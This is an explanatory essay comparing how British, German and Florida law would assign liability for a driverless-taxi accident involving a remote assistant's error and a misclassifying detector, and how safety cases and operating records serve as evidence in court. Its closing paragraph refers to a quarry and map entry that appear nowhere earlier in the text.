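The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for their automated driving systems. It would not create rules on liability, so state courts would still decide whether a company had to pay damages. Under existing federal law, compliance with a vehicle safety standard is not a defence against common-law liability. A court could treat a good safety case as evidence of care but would not have to accept it as proof.

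Supervisors outside the car raise further problems. In his essay *Backroom Drivers*, Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, considers remote assistants critical to safety even if they only give advice (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*, 2026). They can misunderstand a situation or become tired, the connection can fail, and too many cars can request help at once.

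Wansley wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks before an accident but let companies choose how to control them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing. An audit could, for example, give assistants a misleading camera view and check whether they notice. A simulated power cut might have revealed the risk of a queue of waiting Waymo cars before one formed in San Francisco. A city could use emergency geofencing to keep driverless cars away from a fire.

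These measures suit remote assistance because its most serious failures are rare and may affect a whole fleet. They are also more useful than a fixed limit on cars per assistant, which would ignore differences in software and traffic. The proposals are meant to prevent failures and do not determine who pays for them. But if a company failed an audit and changed nothing, a claimant's lawyer would want to present the result to a jury.

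### One accident under three laws

Suppose an empty driverless taxi stops at roadworks and signals a remote assistant to choose a lane. The assistant mistakes a closed lane for the diversion and directs the car into it. The car's detector then classifies a kneeling worker as a traffic cone, and the car hits him. Either a correct choice of lane or a correct classification would have prevented the accident. The worker's losses total 1 million in the local currency. One company operates the taxi and employs the assistant, and another built the car and its software.

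In Britain, assuming the 2024 act is fully in force and the car is authorised, the car's insurer pays the worker £1 million. The worker does not have to prove which mistake mattered more. The insurer can claim from the operator if the assistant was negligent, and from the manufacturer if the detector was defective. The regulator can also act against both companies. The self-driving entity avoids a fine for the car's traffic offence only if the operator's failure *wholly* caused it, and here the detector failed too.

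The result could be different if the assistant had steered the car remotely. The software still controls the car's movements when the assistant only gives advice, but a person might be in control during remote steering. The authorised self-driving feature might then no longer count as engaged, and the insurer's strict liability depends on the feature being engaged. Whether it counts would depend largely on how the authorisation defines switching the feature on and off.

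In Germany, the keeper's insurer pays the €1 million. The assistant, as technical supervisor, is personally liable only if the worker proves negligence, for instance that the assistant approved the lane without enough information to judge it. The manufacturer could be liable for the detector and for the car's failure to reject a dangerous manoeuvre. The insurer may then try to recover some of the money.

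In Florida, the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator under traffic law while it is engaged, but software cannot pay damages. The worker would normally sue the operating company for the assistant's negligence and the manufacturer for a defective design. If the jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the assistant and 60% to the manufacturer, the operating company owes $400,000 and the manufacturer $600,000. If the manufacturer is bankrupt and has no insurance, the worker loses that $600,000, because Florida, unlike some other states, generally does not make one party pay another's share.

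| | Britain, with the 2024 act in force | Germany | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the worker | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer | Each company at fault, for its own share |
| What the worker must prove | The self-driving car at least partly caused the accident | The injury arose from the car's operation | Negligence or a defect |
| Who bears the risk if the manufacturer cannot pay | The insurer or the operator | The insurer or the keeper | The worker |
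| Punitive damages | Very unlikely | No | Possible for especially serious misconduct |

The British and German rules are clearly better for the worker. The American rules may put more pressure on a company that knowingly sells a dangerous design, since punitive damages can far exceed the harm. But this depends on someone being willing to bring an expensive lawsuit and on the company not settling first.

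### The safety case in court

In a negligence case over this accident, the manufacturer could use its safety case to show that it had tested the detector with kneeling people, found few misses and lowered the car's speed near roadworks. This would be good evidence of reasonable care, particularly if independent reviewers had agreed at the time.

The same document could help the worker. If it listed kneeling workers as a known weakness but gave no convincing reason for accepting the risk, the manufacturer could hardly argue that the accident was unforeseeable. If it did not mention them, the worker's lawyer could ask why a company that planned to drive through roadworks had not considered them. Listing the weakness is still better for the manufacturer if it is followed by a good reason for accepting the risk or an effective remedy.

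Operating records may be even more damaging. Suppose the safety case states that assistants see images no more than 1 second old, but the logs show frequent delays of 4 seconds. A worker walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m in that time, enough to step from the pavement into the lane. If managers had received these figures for months and left the safety case unchanged, a jury might consider punitive damages. In Britain, a company that had given the regulator the 1-second figure might also face a charge of providing misleading safety information.

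Under strict liability, the safety case has less influence on whether the victim gets paid. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper owes compensation however good the safety case is. It becomes important later, when the insurer tries to recover the money, the manufacturer argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, or a prosecutor considers whether an individual was careless.

Access to the evidence also differs. Germany requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data such as the software version, the connection delay and any external commands, including when the technical supervisor intervenes or an accident nearly happens. An investigator could then check the assistant's instruction and how long it took to arrive. For London's autonomous taxis, access to vehicle data is likely to determine in many cases whether the driver, the operator or the software supplier is liable, according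 to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*.

Because of these risks, lawyers may advise engineers to write less. A legislature could keep safety discussions out of court, as the United States does with NTSB reports, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. Under the British act, accident inspectors must look for causes without establishing blame, while a separate regulator can demand information and punish companies that conceal it. Prosecutors generally cannot use a person's compulsory answers to the regulator against them, with exceptions such as cases about false information. This protects individuals who speak openly without letting the company hide its test results.

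### When several companies' systems interact

The law is least clear about accidents in which every system works as its maker intended. Suppose two driverless cars from rival companies swerve to avoid each other and one hits a pedestrian. If both cars partly caused the accident, the pedestrian can claim from either insurer under the British act of 2018. How the insurers would then divide the cost is much less clear. Read literally, the act lets the insurer that settles first claim the whole amount from the other, and it excludes the ordinary rules for sharing the cost. A court would have to find a fair solution.

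Recovering money from the manufacturers could be even harder, because each could show that its car behaved reasonably. The new European directive helps a little by requiring courts to consider how a product will foreseeably interact with others. But this requirement suits products that are meant to work together, such as a car and its navigation service, better than rival companies' cars that happen to meet on the road. A court would still have to decide which of two reasonable designs was defective.

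Remote assistance involves more companies, such as the mobile network operator and the firm that employs the assistants, possibly in another country. Contracts between them can settle who reimburses whom, but the victim will rarely have seen these contracts. It is also unclear whether a human assistant's advice could count as part of the product under the European directive. The directive covers some digital services that a product needs to function, but a person's wrong advice over such a service may be negligence rather than a product defect.

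Public authorities may also become part of the chain of responsibility. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, British ministers have had the power since May 2026 to require traffic authorities to supply information about traffic regulation measures for automated vehicles. If an authority forgot to report a road closure and a car drove into the workers there, the car's insurer would have to pay them. Recovering any of that money from the authority would depend on whether it owed the workers a duty of care, which British courts have often been reluctant to find for public bodies.

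The quarry's missing map entry is a similar omission, but the 2018 act would not help a worker injured there if the site were closed to the public. In Britain, the worker would probably claim against the quarry company as the employer and have to prove that the company or its staff were negligent. The manager's failure to enter the repair on the map might be enough, even if nobody established why the detector missed a crouching person in dust.
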